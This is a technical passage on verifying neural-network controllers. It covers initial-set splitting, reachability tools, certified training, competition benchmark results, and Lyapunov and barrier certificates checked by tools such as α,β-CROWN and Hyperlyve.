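When a tool returns "unknown", analysts usually split the initial set into smaller pieces and analyze each one separately. The pieces together cover every starting state, so proving the property for each piece proves it for the whole set. If the tool still fails on some pieces, the analyst at least knows that the property holds for the starting states in the others.

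In the two-neuron loop, a verifier that passes only the range of u to the plant analysis proves |x| < 2 for 7 of the 20 control periods if it starts from the whole set [0.5, 1.5]. Splitting that set into smaller pieces lets it prove the bound for more periods. The table assumes an instantaneous actuator.

| Equal pieces | Control periods proved for every piece |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 16 |
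| 4 | 18 |
| 5 | 20 |

Five pieces are enough for the proof, but the enclosure is still loose. After 2 s its upper bound on x is 1.97, while the true maximum is about 0.72. A verifier that keeps the coefficient shared by x and u proves the requirement without splitting.

### Why smaller pieces help

Narrower sets have fewer undecided neurons. When the initial set is split into five pieces, the neuron ReLU(1 - x) is undecided only over [0.9, 1.1], and the triangle's gap at the kink falls from 0.25 to 0.05. On the other four pieces the network is exactly linear at the first sample, but some of those pieces reach the kink at later samples.

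Smaller pieces also reduce the errors of smooth approximations. Halving a piece's width divides the error of a linear approximation by 4 and the remainder of a degree-3 Taylor polynomial by 16.

Splitting the initial set cannot verify a loop that violates its property. Pieces containing a bad starting state keep failing however small they get, as happened with one interval of starting positions in the Mountain Car study. An analyst who sees failures concentrate in one region should simulate from there before splitting further.

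### How the number of pieces grows

With several state variables, the analyst has to cut the initial set along several axes, and the number of boxes is the product of the slice counts. The table is based on 10 slices per axis and an optimistic analysis time of one millisecond per box.

| Uncertain state variables | Boxes | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 s |
| 4 | 10^4 | 10 s |
| 6 | 10^6 | 17 minutes |
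| 12 | 10^12 | 32 years |

The boxes are independent, so a computer with 64 cores could process 64 of them at once. That would reduce the 32 years to about six months.

The growth is slower if the dominant error shrinks faster than the width. If the error is proportional to the width, reducing it by a factor of 10 takes 10 slices per axis. If it is proportional to the square of the width, four slices per axis are enough, which gives 256 boxes for four variables and about 17 million for twelve. Higher-order methods need fewer boxes, but the number still grows exponentially with the dimension.

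Longer time spans can also require splitting the initial set into more pieces. In the middle piece of the two-neuron controller, passing on only the range of u makes an enclosure 17.5 times as wide every 2 s. To reach the same final width after 4 s instead of 2 s, the analyst would have to split the initial set into 17.5 times as many pieces.

The verifier can avoid this growth by merging the pieces at the end of each control period and cutting the merged set again. If it cuts an interval of width w into k pieces, the merged interval one period later has the width

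(0.949 + 0.205/k)w

With four pieces the width stays the same, and with five it shrinks by about 1% per period, so five pieces are enough for a run of any length. This works well with one state variable, where merging adds no states, but with several variables merging can add more excess than the next cut removes.

### Where, when and along which axis to cut

Uniform splitting cuts the whole initial set into equal boxes before the analysis starts. It is simple and easy to run in parallel, but it uses as much computation on easy regions as on difficult ones. Adaptive splitting first tries a large box and cuts it only if the proof fails or the enclosure grows too much.

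Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, derive a bound that explains where the excess comes from. For a controller that acts continuously and a plant without disturbances, the distance between a trajectory and the computed bounds after time t is at most

e^(ct) × D + L × E × (e^(ct) - 1)/c

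Here D is the distance at the start, E is the largest error of the bounds on the network, L measures how strongly the input affects the plant, and c is the fastest rate at which the bounds can spread anywhere in the region under analysis. Splitting reduces D directly. It also reduces E if the tool computes new network bounds for each piece, and it can reduce c because c is then a maximum over a smaller region.

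Their algorithm decides during the run where and when to cut:

1. Follow each box for a fraction of the control period (a tenth in their vehicle experiments) and measure how much it has widened.
2. Use this to predict its width at the end of the period. If the prediction is within a limit that the user sets, finish the period.
3. Otherwise go back to the start of the period, cut the box in half along every axis and repeat the procedure for each part, down to a maximum depth.

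The user can also stop computing new network bounds below a certain splitting depth. Smaller boxes then reuse the bounds of the larger box around them. Bounding the network usually takes most of the computing time, so the additional boxes require little extra computation.

Harapanahalli and colleagues tested the algorithm on a vehicle with four state variables and a ReLU controller with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Two levels of cuts allow up to 16² = 256 boxes. Each volume in the table is for a single box around all states at 1.25 s.

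| Splitting | New network bounds | Time | Final volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | first level only | 1.85 s | 1.99 |
| Adaptive | first level only | 1.58 s | 1.69 |
| Uniform | both levels | 4.27 s | 0.80 |
| Adaptive | both levels | 3.33 s | 0.79 |

Adaptive splitting saved 14 to 22% of the time and gave slightly smaller sets. Computing new network bounds at the second level changed the volume much more, but it more than doubled the time.

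Halving every axis at once turns one box into 16 with four state variables and 4,096 with twelve. Halving a single axis creates only two, so the choice of axis matters more as the dimension grows. A reasonable rule is to cut the axis of the variable whose uncertainty is estimated to add most to the excess. Harapanahalli and colleagues mention earlier methods that use random simulations to choose the axis, and another that splits according to which neurons are undecided.

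The widest axis is not always the best to split. For the unicycle benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach divided one position coordinate into 3 slices and the heading into 7, and did not split the other coordinate or the speed. The heading range is only 0.01 wide, compared with 0.05 for the position. But the car starts more than 10 units from its goal, and over that distance an uncorrected heading difference of 0.01 would move it sideways by about 0.1.

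### Sets, polynomials, grids and images

Even a single box takes more computation when the plant has more state variables. A box needs only two numbers per variable, but it doesn't represent relations between variables. Taylor models represent these relations with polynomials, and a full polynomial of degree d in n variables has C(n + d, d) terms.

| Variables | Terms at degree 2 | Terms at degree 4 |
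|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 70 |
| 12 | 91 | 1,820 |
| 72 | 2,701 | 1,282,975 |

Each state variable needs its own polynomial, so 72 variables could require about 92 million coefficients at degree 4. Tools save memory by storing only nonzero terms and moving small ones into the interval remainder. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* introduces DiffReach, a tool that fixes the form of the polynomial in advance, keeping only the linear terms and, optionally, the product of each variable with time. This takes at most 10,584 coefficients for 72 variables, and the fixed layout suits graphics processors, which work best on arrays of constant size. However, all other nonlinear terms have to go into the remainder.

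Hamilton-Jacobi reachability covers every state, so it has no initial set to split. It starts from a margin function that is positive at safe states and zero or negative at failure states, and computes the worst margin along the trajectory from each state. For the two-neuron loop, the margin can be 2 - |x|. The run from x = 1.5 peaks at 1.5004, so its worst margin is 0.4996, while any run from x = 2.5 has a negative worst margin. The solver begins at the final time, where the worst margin is the current margin, and works backward by solving a partial differential equation.

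One solution covers all initial states, and its accuracy does not depend on how well a box or zonotope fits the reachable set. But standard solvers store the worst margin on a grid over the whole state space. With 100 points per axis and 8 bytes per value, the grid takes 0.8 gigabytes for a plant with four state variables and 8 terabytes for one with six, about eight times the memory of the 2026 competition's server. Twelve variables would take 10^24 grid points. For the result to be a proof, the method also needs a bound on the grid's numerical error.

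Cameras add dimensions to the controller's input. A grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 values, so splitting each pixel's range in two would give 2^10,000 boxes. Nearly all of them would contain only images the camera could never take, because the image depends on a few state variables and on conditions such as lighting. The taxiing study that compared control frequencies therefore used a second network to generate the image from the aircraft's state.

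*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) leaves the image out of the model. It assumes that the perception system outputs the true state plus an error within known bounds, and that the worst possible error acts on the loop at every moment. If the controller is a neural network, a network verifier bounds its output, the control input, over all state estimates within the error range. The solver then assumes the worst control input within those bounds.

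In the two-neuron loop, the requirement |x| < 2 would still hold with an error of up to 0.1 in the measured x, but the proof would only show that x ends up within 0.2 of zero, no longer that it converges to zero. Lin and colleagues point out that the error bounds can always be made wide enough to cover every perception error that occurs in operation, though this makes the analysis more pessimistic. The dimension of the problem falls from thousands of pixels to a few state variables, but someone has to justify the error bound by other means.

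### Quadrotor and double pendulum

The quadrotor in the 2026 competition has twelve state variables: three positions, three velocities, three angles and three angular rates. Its controller has three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons and acts every 0.1 s. The positions and velocities each start between -0.4 and 0.4, and the angles and rates start at exactly zero. The quadrotor must bring its altitude into the range from 0.94 to 1.06 and keep it there. The time horizon is 5 s.

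The double pendulum has only four state variables, the angles and angular velocities of two links. All four start between 1.0 and 1.3 and must stay between -1.7 and 2 for 1 s, which is 20 control periods. The table shows Sasaki and colleagues' results for the quadrotor and for the pendulum controller labelled "less robust".

| Tool | Quadrotor | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified in 33 s | unknown after 5.6 s |
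| CROWN-Reach | verified in 3,466 s, 1,024 subsets | verified in 67 s, 225 subsets |
| JuliaReach | unknown for the full initial set | verified in 825 s, 72 subsets |

The tools rank differently on the two problems. CORA proved the quadrotor's property about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, but it returned "unknown" on the smaller pendulum problem after 5.6 s. Its developers chose settings that balance precision against computing time, so CORA might decide the pendulum problem with more splitting.

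CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's initial set into 8 slices along each of the three position axes and 2 along one velocity axis, and did not split the other two velocities. The remaining six of the twelve state variables start at exact values and need no splitting, so ten slices along every uncertain axis would have given 10^6 boxes, rather than the 10^12 from splitting all twelve.

JuliaReach proved the quadrotor's property in about 10 s for a smaller initial set, in which each position and velocity lies between -0.004 and 0.004. This box is 100 times narrower than the original along six axes, so it has a trillionth of the volume. Covering the original set would take 10^12 such boxes and, at 10 s each, more than 300,000 years of sequential computing. It would take even longer if the boxes near the edge are harder to verify than the one in the middle.

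On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach divided each of the two angles into 5 slices and each of the two angular velocities into 3. JuliaReach divided each angle into 2 slices and the velocities into 3 and 6. Both proofs succeeded, so the best axes to split may depend as much on where a tool loses precision as on the plant. Implementation also affects running time. JuliaReach took 40 minutes on this problem in 2025 and 14 minutes in 2026, after its developers rewrote its Taylor model libraries.

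The second pendulum controller, labelled "more robust", must meet a tighter requirement, that all four variables stay between -1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 s. All three tools found a violation. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach found theirs by starting from the corner of the initial set where every variable is 1.3. A controller labelled "more robust" can therefore still violate a given property. The results do not show which controller is better, because the two requirements differ.

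The three tools found these violations in 0.4 to 5.6 s. They needed only 2 to 7 s to find one in an airplane benchmark with twelve state variables and six control inputs. A tool can find a violation quickly in any dimension if the violating run starts at an obvious corner of the initial set.

### Systems with up to 72 state variables

DiffReach has produced enclosures for much larger systems. The largest system tested in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* is a swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables and 18 inputs. A spring-like force pulls each quadrotor toward the center of the swarm. The uncertainty is 0.05 in position and velocity, and the analysis covers 2 s in 100 steps of 0.02 s.

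The computation took 0.20 s on one graphics processor, compared with 0.14 s for a single quadrotor. The enclosures of the position variables were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range that 100,000 random simulations covered. The true excess is probably smaller, since random simulations rarely reach the extremes in so many dimensions. If the uncertainty affects three positions and three velocities per aircraft, halving each range once would create 2^36 boxes, about 69 billion. At this size, a tool has to get its precision from how it represents sets, and split only a few important variables.

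The test compares set widths and running times. The paper does not specify a controller or a safety property for the swarm, so the result does not show that DiffReach can prove a requirement for a 72-dimensional neural control loop.

A second test shows why the number of state variables is a poor measure of difficulty. It uses a robot arm with ten joints, 40 state variables and 10 inputs. The joint velocities are uncertain by 0.1 radians per second, and the analysis covers 100 steps of 0.01 s. The table gives the range of positions the tip of the arm can reach.

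| Method | Horizontal width | Vertical width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulations | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 s |
| DiffReach, one set | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 s |
| DiffReach, 64 parts | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.12 s |
| DiffReach, 512 parts | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 s |

Without splitting, the arm's enclosure was 1.75 to 1.96 times as wide as the simulated range. This was looser than the swarm's enclosure, although the arm has 32 fewer state variables and the time span is half as long. In the arm, each joint moves all the links beyond it, so uncertainties combine through many nonlinear terms, whereas the aircraft in the swarm affect one another only through the spring force. Splitting the arm's initial set into 512 parts removed only about 54% of the excess width over the simulated range in the vertical direction and about 30% in the horizontal direction.

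The time span can matter more than the dimension. For a single quadrotor with a neural controller, DiffReach's enclosures had a median of 1.9 times the volume of the simulated range over the basic horizon, but 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. Splitting the initial set along the three angles, into eight parts in total, reduced the second figure to 6.2. These medians exclude runs in which the enclosure became infinite. Splitting reduced the share of such runs from 42% to 24%.

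The safety margin also affects how hard verification is. No tool in the 2026 competition verified the spacecraft docking benchmark, which has four state variables and a linear plant. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear safety condition, which limits the spacecraft's speed depending on its distance from the target. In the corner of the initial set where the spacecraft is nearest and fastest, its speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure can overestimate the speed only slightly before it crosses the limit. JuliaReach succeeded after its developers halved the range of initial velocities, which lowered the highest initial speed to 0.198.

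### Training a controller that is easier to verify

If splitting takes too long, the analyst can ask for a controller that is easier to verify. Ordinary training evaluates a network only at individual states, so it can produce one that behaves well at those states but has steep slopes or many kinks between them, which make its output hard to bound.

Set-based training replaces each individual state with a set of states. The training program passes each set through the network using the same kind of bounding method a verifier uses, then adjusts the weights according to the resulting output set. The developer can then reward a controller both for choosing good actions and for choosing similar actions throughout the set.

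Certified training in DiffReach goes further and includes the plant. For controllers, the quantity that training minimizes is

tracking error + λ log(1 + W)

W is the total width of the enclosures over all state variables and time steps, and the developer chooses the weight λ. The logarithm keeps very large enclosures from dominating the training. Training requires the gradient of W with respect to the network's weights, so every step of the reachability analysis must be differentiable. Because enclosures can grow enormously early in training, the program starts with a single time step and gradually lengthens the horizon, while reducing the initial uncertainty from a larger value to the intended one.

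Training a controller to produce smaller enclosures can worsen its control performance. Suppose training makes the two-neuron controller gentler, with a slope of -0.6 instead of -1 in its middle piece. If the verifier passes on only the range of u, the enclosure grows to 8.5 times its initial width after 2 s, compared with 17.5 times for the original controller. But x shrinks only to 0.81 times its initial value, compared with 0.35 times. Proving |x| < 2 still requires splitting the initial set into five pieces, because the narrower enclosures stay closer to the limit. Training that rewards only narrow enclosures therefore may not make a property easier to prove.

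*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* reports DiffReach experiments that compare ordinary and certified training over 1,000 random initial sets, on a quadrotor and on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped object. Certified training slightly worsened prediction and tracking but gave much tighter enclosures. In a separate test with large disturbances, certified models with a planner that accounts for the reachable set succeeded more often than ordinary models with an ordinary planner. Because that comparison changes both the models and the planner, it does not isolate the effect of training.

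Training covers only a sample of initial sets, so a small W during training is not a proof. The analyst still has to verify the finished network over the full initial set and repeat the verification after every retraining.

### The navigation benchmark

The competition includes a benchmark designed to measure how training affects verification. A simple robot with four state variables (two coordinates, an angle and a speed) must avoid a square obstacle for 6 s and be inside a goal region at the end. Its coordinates each start between 2.9 and 3.1, and its angle and speed start at zero. The controller acts every 0.2 s.

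Sasaki and colleagues provide two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs and a tanh output. The standard one comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the robust one from set-based training.

| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified in 412 s | verified in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified in 135 s, 640 subsets | verified in 22 s, 25 subsets |
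| JuliaReach | not verified | verified in 7.6 s |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the robust controller than on the standard one, which it could verify only by recursive splitting, where a set is cut again whenever its proof fails. CROWN-Reach needed about 26 times fewer subsets for the robust controller but was only 6 times faster. It processes subsets in parallel, so its running time may not fall in proportion to their number. The number of subsets therefore better indicates how much easier the analysis became. A fourth tool, immrax, which assumes continuous feedback, verified the robust controller in 33 s with 225 subsets. It has no listed result for the standard controller.

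The plant, initial set, property and architecture are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the trained weights. The advantage is not specific to one tool, because CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach also benefited, though they bound the network with different methods. This matters because CORA's developers helped develop the training method, which might have favored sets that CORA handles well.

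It is less clear which property of the weights made the difference. The robust controller may be easier to bound, or it may steer the robot farther from the obstacle. Both controllers satisfy the requirement, but the competition report does not compare their control effort, their distance from the obstacle or their behavior from other starting positions, so it does not show whether robust training made any of these worse.

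The benchmark has only one network from each training method, so it also cannot show how much the result depends on chance. Two standard controllers trained from different random starting weights might differ a lot in verification time. To measure the typical benefit, researchers would have to train several networks with each method, on several plants, and report control performance alongside the verification results.

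## Proving safety or stability with a certificate instead of stepping through time

Stepping a set of states forward covers only a finite time, and the overestimate of the reachable states can grow with every control period. A certificate is a function of the state that avoids both problems. At every state in a suitable region, it has to satisfy a condition only over a single control period or on its rate of change at an instant.

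### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function V works like stored energy: it is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. Let g(x) be the state one control period after x. Li and colleagues give three conditions on a region S around the resting point:

1. V is zero at the resting point and positive at every other state in S.
2. V(g(x)) ≤ (1 - κ)V(x) for every x in S, with a fixed κ greater than 0.
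3. g(x) lies in S for every x in S.

After k periods, V is at most (1 - κ)^k times its initial value, so every run that starts in S converges to the resting point. Without the third condition, called forward invariance, a run could leave S and reach states where V need not decrease. If the controller acts continuously, the second condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ -κV(x), where ∇V is the gradient of V and f(x) is the rate of change of the state.

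A barrier function h proves safety without proving convergence. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines it through the set of states where h ≥ 0. This set must contain every initial state and no unsafe state, and no trajectory may leave it. For a smooth h, a common way to guarantee that no trajectory leaves is to require ∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ -αh(x) for some positive α. Then h may decrease, but the maximum allowed rate of decrease shrinks to zero as h approaches zero.

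### Three checks for the two-neuron loop

The earlier algebra for the two-neuron loop with an instantaneous actuator amounts to checking the Lyapunov function V = x² on |x| < 2, with one line for each piece of the controller.

| Sampled x | x one period later | Why x² decreases |
|---|---|---|
| -1 ≤ x < 1 | 0.949x | 0.900x² is less than x², except at x = 0 |
| 1 ≤ x < 2 | x - 0.0513(2 - x) | still positive, but smaller |
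| -2 < x < -1 | x + 0.0513(2 + x) | mirror image of the previous row |

These three checks replace the 15 pattern sequences over 20 periods and cover any number of periods. V falls by about 10% per period in the middle piece, but only 0.5% at x = 1.9. No fixed κ works up to x = 2, so the conditions of Li and colleagues hold on a slightly smaller region, such as |x| ≤ 1.9 with κ = 0.005.

The real actuator adds y to the state, and then x² is no longer enough. If a period starts at x = 0 and y = 1, the remaining actuator output pushes x up to about 0.001, so x² rises from zero. A small extra term fixes this:

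V = x² + 0.001y²

The region is now |x| ≤ 1.9 and |y| ≤ 1. In the middle piece, one period gives

x⁺ = 0.9498x + 0.00105y, y⁺ = -x

The second equation omits a term of relative size e^(-100). V therefore falls by about 0.0969x² - 0.0020xy + 0.0010y², which is positive unless x and y are both zero. In the outer pieces, x² falls by at least 0.011, while the y term can add at most 0.001. The same formulas show that no run leaves the region.

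These checks apply only at the sample times. Between samples, the actuator's lag can raise |x| by at most 0.002, so |x| stays below 1.91. The certificate proves the original requirement, |x| < 2, for all time, not just for 2 s, and also proves convergence.

### Where the obstacles return

Someone has to find the function first. In the example, if the weight on y² is 0.05 instead of 0.001, the middle piece still passes, but V rises from the state x = 1.9, y = 0. The loop is equally stable with either weight, so a failed check does not show whether the loop is unstable or the certificate is unsuitable. For larger systems, researchers often train a neural network to serve as the certificate. A verifier searches for states that violate the conditions, the training program adds them to its data, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds none.

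The condition must also hold over the whole region, including states that no run from the initial set visits. Over the initial set [0.5, 1.5] only one of the controller's two neurons is undecided, but over [-1.9, 1.9] both are. The expression to bound combines the certificate, the controller and the plant, so dependency loss can occur between any of them. If the controller is sampled and the plant is nonlinear, the analyst still has to bound the plant's motion, but only over one control period.

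The decrease in V shrinks to zero as x approaches the resting point. In the middle piece with the instantaneous actuator, V falls by about 0.1x² per period. Suppose a verifier bounds V before and after the period separately, for x between two positive numbers a and b. It can prove the decrease only if b is less than 1.054a, so the intervals must get narrower in proportion to their distance from zero. Covering the range from 0.01 to 1 takes 88 intervals, and covering the range from 0.000001 to 1 takes 263. No finite number of these intervals reaches zero, so verifiers often leave out a small region around the resting point and prove only that runs enter it. Convergence inside that region needs a separate argument, which is easy here because the loop is linear near zero.

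Certificates built from ReLUs add one more difficulty, because they have no gradient at their kinks. This is harmless in discrete time, where the condition only compares two values of V. In continuous time the analyst can use the upper Dini derivative, which measures how fast V changes in the direction in which the state is moving:

D⁺V(x) = limsup, as δ falls to 0, of (V(x + δf(x)) - V(x))/δ

Suppose V has slope 1 to the left of x = 1 and slope 2 to the right. V has no ordinary derivative at x = 1, but if the state moves left from there at speed 0.5, the Dini derivative is -0.5.

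### Sums of squares and semidefinite programs

A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can never be negative. To show that a polynomial is nonnegative only on a region, an analyst can write it as a combination of expressions that are nonnegative there. For the second row of the table,

x² - (x⁺)² = 0.1052(2 - x)(x - 1) + 0.0999(2 - x)

Both terms are nonnegative for x between 1 and 2, and anyone can check the identity by multiplying it out. Searching for such identities means solving a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem whose unknown is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The same program can include the coefficients of V as unknowns if the closed-loop dynamics are fixed polynomials.

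A ReLU fits into this framework exactly. Its output v for an argument z satisfies

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v(v - z) = 0

But every neuron adds a variable. For a plant with four state variables and a certificate condition of degree 4, the matrix has 15 rows. Adding a network with 100 neurons increases that to 5,565 rows and about 15 million unknown entries, unless the solver exploits special structure.

The restriction to polynomials can also rule out a proof. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use a test system that Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo constructed for this purpose:

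x1' = -x1 + x1x2, x2' = -x2

Every run of the system converges to zero, but no polynomial Lyapunov function exists for the whole plane. One can exist on a bounded box. In tests by Yarbrough and colleagues, the tool Fossil searched for polynomial certificates and found one for the box [-10, 10]² in 11.6 s. When they made the box ten times as wide in x1, Fossil timed out after an hour.

### Logic solvers and mixed-integer programs

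A verifier can also use a solver to search for a state where V is not positive or does not decrease. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid. Fossil and another tool, LyZNet, use the solver dReal, which handles nonlinear functions up to a numerical tolerance δ. Close to the resting point, the conditions hold by a margin smaller than δ, so dReal cannot rule out a violation there. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, Fossil therefore excludes a region around that point with a radius of about 0.0001, and LyZNet excludes one with a radius of about 0.01.

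If the certificate, the controller and a discrete-time plant are all piecewise affine, the conditions become a mixed-integer program. The two-neuron loop with V = |x| needs six ReLUs, compared with 40 for unrolling the loop over 20 periods. Two of the six are for the controller, two for V at the start of the period and two for V at the end. Li and colleagues find that solver-based and convex methods typically scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors.

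### Branch-and-bound with α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, combines CROWN's linear bounds with repeated splitting of the domain. It accepts only boxes as domains, whereas the natural region for a certificate is a sublevel set, the set of states where V is below some level ρ. If V has to decrease in the whole box, the check can fail even though a valid certificate exists. Li and colleagues instead require at least one of two statements to hold at each state x in the box B:

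- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x lies outside the region of interest; or
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 - κ)V(x), and g(x) lies in B.

For the two-neuron loop with an instantaneous actuator, B can be [-2, 2], with ρ = 3.61 and κ = 0.005. States with |x| ≥ 1.9 satisfy the first statement and all others satisfy the second.

This form also covers disturbances. If a disturbance raises V by at most v in each period, runs stay in the region as long as v/κ ≤ ρ. In the example, v can be as large as 0.018.

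In continuous time, V must decrease wherever its value lies between two levels, c1 and c2. Wherever the region V ≤ c2 touches a face of the box, the motion must not point outward. If both conditions hold, every run that starts with V below c2 brings V below c1 in finite time. The conditions also involve the gradient of V, so the verifier adds the steps of the gradient calculation to its graph of operations.

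The verification itself has three stages:

1. Search for a violation by gradient descent from many starting states.
2. If the search finds none, bound the condition over the whole box once.
3. If the bound is too loose, split the box in two and repeat, discarding each part as soon as its bound proves the condition.

The simplest rule splits the longest side of the box. An alternative multiplies each side's length by the slope of the linear lower bound in that direction and splits the side with the largest product. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at a time.

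The bounds are also differentiable, so certified training can adjust the controller and certificate together to lower the bound on the violation over entire boxes.

### The competition's Lyapunov benchmark

The 2026 competition for neural network verifiers included a benchmark of this kind, LSNC-ReLU, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists it with six inputs and 275 parameters. The plant is a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, but a small ReLU network replaces its equations, so the complete condition contains only ReLUs. Each of the 80 tasks is to check whether the Lyapunov condition holds on a ring c1 < V(x) < c2 with randomly chosen levels. The average time limit was less than half a minute.

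| Tool | Rings proved | Rings with a violation found |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 |

Ladner and colleagues list no proof by any other tool. Vibecheck also uses branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. NNV and PyRAT found most of the violations but proved nothing, which suggests that proofs are much harder to find than counterexamples.

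The benchmark leaves out some of the difficulty. The rings exclude the resting point, where the margin shrinks to zero. The proofs also apply to the network that imitates the quadrotor, so a proof about the quadrotor itself would have to bound the difference between the two.

A second benchmark, cersyve, tests safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Tools must show that the certificate respects the safety constraint and is forward invariant over the whole bounded state space. The benchmark's networks, which include the controller and the dynamics, have roughly 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 verification problems, proving the property in six and finding a violation in the other six. CORA and PyRAT each missed only one proof. More tools could verify these networks than the one in LSNC-ReLU, even though these have more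 parameters, so parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a certificate is to check.

### Checking a certificate region by region

Hyperlyve, the tool by Yarbrough and colleagues, uses a ReLU network as the Lyapunov function and lists all its linear regions. Within one region V is affine and its gradient is constant, so the nonlinearity in the decrease condition comes only from the closed-loop dynamics. The tool makes three tests:

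1. V must be exactly zero at the resting point.
2. V must be positive at every corner of every region, apart from the resting point. An affine function takes its minimum over a bounded polyhedron at a corner, so V is then positive everywhere else too.
3. In each region, the largest value of ∇V·f(x) must be negative. Hyperlyve bounds f with linear functions, tightens the result with linear programs and splits the domain when necessary.

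The resting point must be a corner of some region, because an affine function on a region can have an isolated minimum only at a corner. Hyperlyve guarantees this by setting the constants in the first hidden layer to zero, so all of that layer's hyperplanes pass through the resting point.

Hyperlyve lists the regions one network layer at a time. Each region of one layer contains its own separate set of regions of the next, so parallel workers can divide the task without visiting the same region twice. Within a layer, a worker crosses from one region to its neighbor, as in Vincent and Schwager's marching method.

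Yarbrough and colleagues prove that a negative derivative inside the regions is enough, with no separate test on the boundaries. By continuity, V cannot increase on a boundary. A run could avoid the resting point only by circling forever along boundaries where V stays constant, but that path would have sharp corners, which a smooth system cannot follow. The proof assumes that the closed loop is continuously differentiable and that the controller acts continuously, so it covers their tanh controllers but not the sampled ReLU controller of the two-neuron loop.

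They also prove that checking a piecewise-affine Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, both for positivity and for the decrease condition. For positivity, the difficulty lies in finding the regions, and the test takes polynomial time if all their corners are given. For the decrease condition, they start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a quadratic function is nonnegative anywhere in a polyhedron, and choose the dynamics so that ∇V·f equals that function within a single region. Listing the regions therefore removes the difficulty caused by the certificate's kinks, but the plant's dynamics can still make the decrease condition hard to check.

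The other half of the proof assumes that a computer can check a violating state in polynomial time. This is not obvious for every smooth system, because computing sines and tanh can require rounding. The claim is safest for simple polynomial dynamics.

### How fast Hyperlyve is

Yarbrough and colleagues report that Hyperlyve lists regions more than 150 times faster than Relucent on an ACAS Xu aircraft network. On the same network, it is 44 times faster than RPM, the tool by Vincent and Schwager.

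| Network | Inputs | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | 1 | 236 | 2.7 | 105.2 | 4.6 |
| Lyapunov function for a six-node epidemic | 6 | 284 | wrong result | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Lunar lander controller | 8 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| Taxiing controller | 2 | 280,217 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 77.6 |
| Aircraft formation controller | 8 | 6,370,164 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 940.2 |

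Hyperlyve took 4.6 s on each of the three smallest networks, and another tool was faster each time. The constant time suggests a fixed overhead that is worthwhile only when there are many regions. RPM gave a wrong result for the Lyapunov function because it cannot handle many hyperplanes meeting at one point.

The next comparison covers both finding a certificate and verifying it. The method in the "Two-stage" column first estimates the region of attraction and then verifies it with α,β-CROWN. Its times include both stages.

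| System | State variables | Fossil | LyZNet | Two-stage | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system, box [-10, 10]² | 2 | 11.6 s | 225 s | 410 s | 8.3 s |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 703 s | 318 s | 595 s | 11 s |
| Robot arm with neural controller | 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | no usable result | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic with 3 nodes | 3 | 2.6 s | 150 s | not run | 7.0 s |
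| Epidemic with 7 nodes | 7 | 642 s | not run | not run | 13 s |
| Epidemic with 10 nodes | 10 | over 1 hour | not run | not run | 77 s |

Only the pendulum and the robot arm have a neural controller. The pendulum's controller has two layers of 6 tanh neurons, and the pendulum's certificate has 37 regions. The arm's controller has four layers of 64 neurons, and the arm's certificate, which has three layers of 14 ReLUs, has 3,010 regions. The arm's certificate covers a small domain, with angles and angular velocities between -π/8 and π/8. Fossil was faster on the epidemic models with three and four nodes.

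Yarbrough and colleagues contrast Hyperlyve, which checks an entire given domain, with methods that certify only a region of attraction. But the three tests do not check whether runs stay in the domain. In the polynomial system, the run from x1 = x2 = 5 goes far outside the box [-10, 10]², reaching x1 ≈ 55 before it turns back. The tests do not check V outside the box. They directly support only convergence from a sublevel set of V that fits inside the box, up to the hole around the resting point.

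In a third experiment, every tool received the same ReLU Lyapunov function, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck had to verify it over the whole domain at once.

| Valid Lyapunov function for | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with neural controller | 14.7 s | 6.9 s | 6.5 s |
| Lorenz system, 3 state variables | 32.7 s | 8.4 s | 11.7 s |
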